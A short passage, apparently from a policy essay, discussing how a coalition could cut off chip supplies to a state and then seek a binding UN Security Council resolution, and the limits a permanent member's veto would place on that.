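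A Council resolution would help with this, since almost every government has accepted the Council's authority. It would also require all UN members to apply the sanctions, including those whose companies might otherwise replace the lost supplies, and it would override conflicting trade agreements. A coalition could therefore cut off chip supplies first and ask the Council for a binding order afterwards. It might well get one unless the target state was an ally of a permanent member, in which case the coalition would probably have to rely on the chip cutoff alone.
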